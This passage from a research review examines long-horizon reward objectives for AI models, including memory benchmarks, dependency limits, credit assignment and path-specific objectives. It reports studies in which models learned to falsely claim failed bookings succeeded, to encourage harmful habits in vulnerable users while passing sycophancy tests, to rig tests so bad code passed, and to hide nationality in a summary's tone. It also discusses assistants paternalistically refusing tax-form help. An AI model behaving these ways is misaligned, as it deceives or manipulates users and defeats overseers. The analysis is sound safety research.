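*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that spans many sessions. Each of 100 simulated users has three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as ending every reply with the key points. Each user works with the assistant on 20 problems from each of five collections of mathematics, logic, medical and general-knowledge questions, one problem per session. After each session, the assistant writes notes on the user's preferences, which it reads at the start of the next.

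The researchers also trained two small models to write better notes. The reward for a set of notes $q$ was

$$R(q, E) = R_{\text{coverage}}(q, E) + R_{\text{format}}(q),$$

where $E$ is the set of messages in which the user complained that the assistant had ignored a preference. A language model judged whether the notes covered all these complaints without inventing anything. The second term rewarded notes in the right format.

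| Assistant | Problems solved, no memory | With memory | With memory, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | Not trained |

With the largest model, memory also reduced complaints per session from about three to two. Some of the gain in problems solved follows from the experiment's design, because simulated users refuse to use a helpful reply that ignores a preference. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be less strict. They also had 19 people work with assistants over three sessions. By the third session, a typical coding conversation took six turns with memory and ten without.

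Remembering preferences is useful, but it differs from making people more capable. The researchers describe a user's final answer as what the user learned, but the user writes it with the assistant's help. The simulated users are also no better at mathematics in session 20 than in session 1. If a student preferred complete solutions, better notes would help the assistant supply them sooner.

Although the benchmark covers 20 sessions, the training reward scores only the notes on a conversation that has just ended, and nothing that happens in the next conversation changes the score. The number of sessions in a benchmark therefore doesn't reliably show how many sessions the training objective covers, and neither number shows whether the objective rewards users' skill. Memory could still support a better objective if the notes also recorded what the user could do alone.

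### A weighted mixture

The most complete objective on paper comes from research on chatbots for emotional support. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, argue that such chatbots should preserve or strengthen people's ability to manage emotions, cope with problems, make their own decisions and stay connected to others. They propose to maximise a weighted sum,

$$J = w_1 J_{\text{reply}} + w_2 J_{\text{conversation}} + w_3 J_{\text{long-term}} + w_4 J_{\text{ending}},$$

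within limits on dependency, autonomy and social connection. The first two terms score individual replies and the change in the user over one conversation. The third is the user's average capability across sessions, with a bonus for coping better than expected given the stress they faced. The fourth covers what happens when the service ends or the company replaces the model, including how distressed users are and whether they find other support.

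An ordinary reward for single replies is the special case where $w_1 = 1$ and all other weights are zero. The proposal does not specify the weights.

The limit on dependency shows how far the proposal is from use. Wang and colleagues define dependency as the share of difficult moments that a person takes to the chatbot:

$$\text{Dep} = \frac{N_{\text{chatbot}}}{N_{\text{chatbot}} + N_{\text{alone}} + N_{\text{people}}}.$$

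As with the delegation level, the company sees only what people bring to the chatbot, so it would have to ask users about the rest.

Nobody has trained a model on this objective, and the researchers say that training must wait until the measurements exist. They read the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional dialogue and found none that measured users' capability or followed them over time. A few of the papers may have done so without mentioning it in the title or abstract, but the practice is clearly uncommon.

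### Credit for one reply among thousands

Suppose a developer had a good test of unaided skill at the end of a year. A user who had 200 sessions of ten replies each would have received 2,000 replies and taken one test. The developer would have to work out which replies deserved credit for the result. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is much harder here than within a single conversation.

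Buçinca and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving each person only one kind of help on a topic between two tests, so they could credit the later result to that kind of help. But an ordinary user gets hints, explanations and finished work in the same week, along with help from teachers and coworkers.

Discounting can make the problem worse. The learning version of their software used a discount factor of 0.99 per question, so a reward 24 questions later kept 79% of its value. With the same factor per reply, a reward 2,000 replies later would keep about two billionths of its value. A factor of 0.9999 would keep 82%, but the reward for any one reply would then include the effects of everything else that happened that year.

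That is a serious problem because the effect of a single reply is so small. Suppose a good hint raises a year-end score by 0.001 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for trial sizes, detecting that effect would take about 16 million people in each group. If an assistant gave 200 such hints and their effects added up, the difference would be 0.2 standard deviations, and 400 people per group would be enough. Developers can therefore use year-end tests to compare two ways of behaving with far fewer people than they would need to compare two individual replies.

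More frequent tests would also help. If users took a short unaided test each month, the reward would need to credit a reply only for its contribution to the next test, and a model of the user's skill could estimate how much that improvement would affect the user's later skill. Chung and colleagues do something similar when they update a student's estimated skill after every problem. The estimate has to be accurate, since any error in it becomes an error in the reward.

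### Too few people and too little time

Long objectives also need many people. A developer can treat thousands of separate conversations as thousands of results, but sessions with the same person tend to resemble one another. If $n$ people each have $m$ sessions and the results for one person have a correlation of $\rho$, the sessions carry about as much information on the average result as

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

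sessions with different people. For 100 people with 100 sessions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 sessions are worth about 198. For a year-end test, each person supplies only one result however often they use the assistant.

Reinforcement learning also works by repeated small updates, each based on fresh results. If every update had to wait for a year-end test, ten updates would take ten years. Offline learning can reuse the same records many times, but only to choose between kinds of behaviour that the records contain. Buçinca and colleagues' records contained 3,408 assisted decisions across 64 situations and four kinds of help, or about 13 for each combination. This small number probably helps explain why a weak effect on learning was hard for the software to detect.

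People's goals may change while the developer waits. Someone who starts the year learning Spanish for a job abroad may lose the job offer in March and want only quick translations after that. A reward fixed in January would keep favouring lessons they no longer wanted. Scoring the year by the goals people have in December would avoid this, but it could reward an assistant for changing those goals. Mehri and colleagues note that their simulated users' preferences don't change. Wang and colleagues would let users adjust the limits on dependency and autonomy.

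Dropout is a bigger problem for training than for a trial, because a trained model learns to act on any bias that dropout introduces. In Taipei, 1,047 students enrolled and the researchers analysed 770, after excluding those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were not comparable for other reasons. The share who left did not differ significantly between the two groups. A training algorithm that ignored people who left could learn to drive away those who were struggling. One that scored every departure as zero would learn to keep people coming back, much like Steyvers and Mayer's planner, and would treat someone who left because they had learned enough as a failure. The only good solution is to test some of the people who leave.

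Finally, as in a long trial, the model may be replaced before the results arrive. The Taipei students' chatbot was based on GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

But the Taipei tutor keeps the part that chooses problems separate from the chatbot that discusses them. A developer could replace the chatbot's language model and keep the records of how students progress from easy problems to hard ones. A general assistant could have a similar small planner that decides when to offer a hint, an explanation or a finished answer. The developer could train that planner slowly while replacing the language model every few months, but would still have to check the planner after each replacement, because a better model's hints may teach more or reveal more of the answer.

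## Incentives to influence users under longer horizons

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers turn signs of deskilling in users' messages into a training reward. The main objection to this, and to any reward that spans sessions, is that it can train the assistant to change the user. If the reward depends on someone's later skills, habits or wishes, training reinforces anything the assistant does that shifts these in the rewarded direction, including things the person would object to.

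### An example with two sessions

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her learn to write reports, and rates each session from 0 to 1. The assistant can coach her, or it can spend the first session convincing her that nobody needs to write reports anymore. This annoys her, but by the second session she only wants finished reports, which are much easier to provide than coaching.

| First session | Rating | What she wants in session 2 | Best rating in session 2 | Total |
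|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach her | 0.7 | To learn | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Talk her out of learning | 0.5 | Finished reports | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A policy trained on one session at a time coaches the user and doesn't try to change what she wants, because coaching earns a reward of 0.7 in the first session and talking her out of learning earns only 0.5. A policy trained on the total reward from both sessions talks her out of learning. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ on the second session, it does so whenever $0.5 + \gamma > 0.7 + 0.7\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ is above two-thirds.

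All her ratings are sincere. But judged by her original wishes, a finished report in the second session might be worth only 0.2, which would lower the total to 0.7, half the total for coaching.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to cases where the system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one reduces the reward by 100 points, judged by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one adds 100. The system gains reward overall from showing them only if it plans more than two steps ahead.

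However, a longer horizon is not always worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that it makes more kinds of influence possible and gives a system time to recover the reward it gives up to exert that influence, but it can also include harm that a shorter horizon leaves out. For example, a recommender with the shortest possible horizon chooses clickbait, which a longer horizon may prevent.

### Incentives that training has not yet found

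An incentive can exist without affecting what a model learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study recommenders that predict what users will click. Such a system can become more accurate by making better predictions, by making users more predictable, or by driving unpredictable users away. If training optimizes only for accuracy on the current click, the system may never learn to influence users in the last two ways, and the incentive to do so stays hidden.

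To test when algorithms act on this incentive, the researchers built a small game in which a player that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An algorithm meant to maximize only its current-round reward should never cooperate, and the basic version almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many players side by side and periodically replaced the lowest scorers with copies of the highest. With large groups of players, cooperation often became common, although the reward had not changed. In a simulated news service, the same kind of outer loop made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further.

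AI companies have outer loops too, since a developer may train every version of an assistant on single conversations and then launch the one that brings the most users back after a month. This selects for long-run influence on users even though no training reward extends beyond a conversation. The selection pressure is weak when there are only a handful of versions to choose from.

### Experiments with user feedback

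*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the tool for making bookings failed without the user being able to see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

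The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Filtering the training data with another language model sometimes helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead began steering users away from booking.

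These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so manipulation does not require a long horizon. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. The study is good evidence that training on exploitable feedback can produce manipulation, at least with simulated users, but it doesn't show that counting more sessions makes manipulation worse.

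Later work with real users found a fairly harmless case of the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. The version that gave these reactions the most weight used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, because affectionate goodbyes had attracted such reactions.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) extend the horizon to days in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, a study of the mental health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would return on later days. They used its predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations, and used a separate model to estimate how many users would come back.

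| Replies chosen to increase | Predicted retention (percentage points) | Other changes in simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits only | +0.78 | Few |
| User agreement only | +1.47 | Shorter messages, fewer signs of distress |
| Message length only | −1.08 | More signs of distress |
| A weighted mix of 26 signals | +1.54 | More appreciation and positive feeling |

Training directly for return visits achieved little, because predicted return visits barely differed between replies. Training only for user agreement achieved 95% of the gain from the full mixture. Zhu and colleagues interpret the fall in distress as users confiding less rather than feeling better. A long-run objective can therefore provide too weak a training signal until a developer adds short-run signals, and the simplest one that works may be a form of flattery.

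They deployed only a version trained on the mixture. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, seven-day retention rose by 2.60 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. Careful screening can evidently avoid the worst objectives. But most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which develops Ash, and the test did not measure how well people coped without the chatbot. Higher retention could mean that the chatbot was helping people, that they were becoming dependent on it, or both.

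### What a reward for skill would encourage

Rewarding unaided skill removes the temptation in the report-writing example, since talking someone out of learning would lower their test score. It creates others.

One way for an assistant to raise its users' average skill gain is to coach only people who learn fast. Suppose half of its users gain 0.10 on a skill test each month and the other half gain 0.02. The average gain is 0.06. If the slow learners give up and leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 0.10, although nobody has learned more. This closely resembles a recommender's incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Even if the developer also tested the people who left, training might still mostly reinforce what works for fast learners, because their scores respond most to what the assistant does.

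Another incentive is to steer users towards skills that are easy to test. Someone starting a business may want help with spreadsheet formulas and with judging whether a plan makes sense. A ten-minute test can measure skill with formulas well but can hardly measure judgment, so an assistant would get more reward by steering conversations towards formulas. If users chose their own tests, it would get more reward by persuading them to choose easy ones.

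The third problem would remain even with a perfect test. Suppose an adult asks an assistant to fill in a tax form. Doing so earns 0.9. Coaching the person through it earns 0.6 and raises their skill by 0.1. If the developer has given skill a weight of 5, coaching earns

$$0.6 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.1,$$

and training favours refusing to fill in the form. This is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. An adult can reasonably decide that tax forms are not worth learning. A student who enrols in a course has agreed to some unwelcome practice, but a person who opens a chatbot usually hasn't.

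An assistant's stated good intentions would be little reassurance. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and often accepted deceiving users for their supposed benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the reply.

An assistant that hands over every answer also influences its users, because it shapes what they can do and what they come to expect. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support well-being, says that preference labels from single sessions favour agreement and validation even when these make later outcomes worse. An assistant trained on a short horizon can therefore influence its users just as much as one trained on a longer horizon, without anyone having checked the effects of that influence.

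### Goals set by the user

The obvious way to address both manipulation and paternalism is to let users set the goal and score later sessions against it. In the report-writing example, coaching would then earn 1.4, while talking the woman out of learning would earn only 0.7. The person with the tax form could set the weight on skill to zero.

People change their minds, like the Spanish learner whose job offer fell through. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order some. If the assistant is rewarded for her later satisfaction, it has an incentive to soothe her health worries until she stops caring.

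Holding to a person's original goal can also justify changing them. In another example, Derek most wants to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that judged every later year by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Users could revise their goals, but assistants are poor at noticing unstated revisions. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which life events changed what users wanted. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Adding memory did not solve this, because the conversations mentioned the event but never stated the new preference. Asking users about their goals from time to time would help, as would goals that expire, such as "coach me until the exam in June". Neither would show whether the assistant had provoked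 a change of mind.

Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, which allows influence only if every set of preferences the person might come to hold would rate the result at least as good as having no assistant. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

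### Excluding causal routes

A more technical reply is to let the user's preferences change but give the assistant no credit for changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Their objective counts all of an action's effects on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

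The paper's example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent values the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

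For the report writer, the delicate part is what she wants. The objective becomes

$$J(a) = r_1(a) + r_2(a, z_0),$$

where $a$ is what the assistant does in the first session, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ratings, and $z_0$ is what she would have wanted in the second session if the assistant had simply coached her. Talking her out of learning now earns at most 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, less than the 1.4 for coaching. If she later loses interest because she changes jobs, the assistant can still give her finished reports.

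This method removes the incentive to manipulate users but not the side effects. In a simulated recommender, it slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method also requires an estimate of what the person would have wanted otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot separate the effects along different causal paths without further assumptions.

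When a user is learning a skill, it is even harder to separate influence through what they want from influence through what they learn. A developer would want to exclude the first and keep the second, but good teachers often work by making students want to learn. If the reward excluded the first, the assistant would get no credit for inspiring someone to practise and no penalty for boring them so much that they gave up the subject.

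### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with another kind of influence: influence over what people expect to happen. If users rate a shopping assistant before their purchase arrives, the assistant can earn high ratings by exaggerating what the product does. The method has a language model simulate the user's decision and its outcome, and collects the rating only after revealing some of that outcome.

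In a test of the result, 200 people each shopped for a product that met a given requirement. Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

| Training feedback | Rating at the time | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Purchases regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
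| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that considering what happens after a conversation can reduce deception, at least when the consequence is simple and quickly known.

However, Liang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed, and their experiment guaranteed this by telling participants what they needed. A woman who no longer wanted to write reports might later be grateful for the conversation that changed her mind, and her feedback in hindsight would then reward the manipulation. To reward gains in skill, the simulation would also have to predict how much someone learns from a hint, and simulated students do this badly.

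### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

Short-horizon training can still take the future into account if someone else does the forecasting. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}.$$

Training does not pass reward back from later steps, so in the report-writing example, the reward of 1.0 from the second session does not count towards the first. Training favors coaching unless the overseer's approval for talking the woman out of learning is at least 0.2 higher than for coaching her.

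In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. When each step kept the same reward but later rewards no longer counted toward earlier steps, the model scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on proper tests. In a simple grid world, lengthening the training horizon made cheating more likely. This is direct evidence for the objection, though the setting is far removed from conversation.

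Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also criticise feedback based on simulated outcomes. They trained a model to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and rewarded it according to what a fixed second model decided after reading the summary. The first model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Macina and colleagues' tutors similarly got a simulated student to repeat the answer.

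In a conversation-level reward for an assistant, the overseer's approval would be a proxy for continuation value, the value of what happens after the conversation ends. The designers' theory of learning served a similar purpose in the Taipei programming tutor.

The method cannot prevent harm that takes only one step, such as flattery, and an assistant could still learn to impress the overseer with conversations that only look like good teaching. An assistant trained this way also misses useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In January 2025, the method's designers did not recommend it for the systems of the time. It also leaves the question of paternalism open, because an overseer who values skill highly may approve of an assistant refusing to fill in the tax form.

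The overseer's forecasts could also be wrong. A developer would want to correct them with long-run tests of users' skill, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that basing approval on the results of the assistant's own actions restores the original incentives. Revising the overseer after every annual test would in effect create an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Still, one revision a year gives far fewer chances to find a harmful strategy than thousands of training updates.
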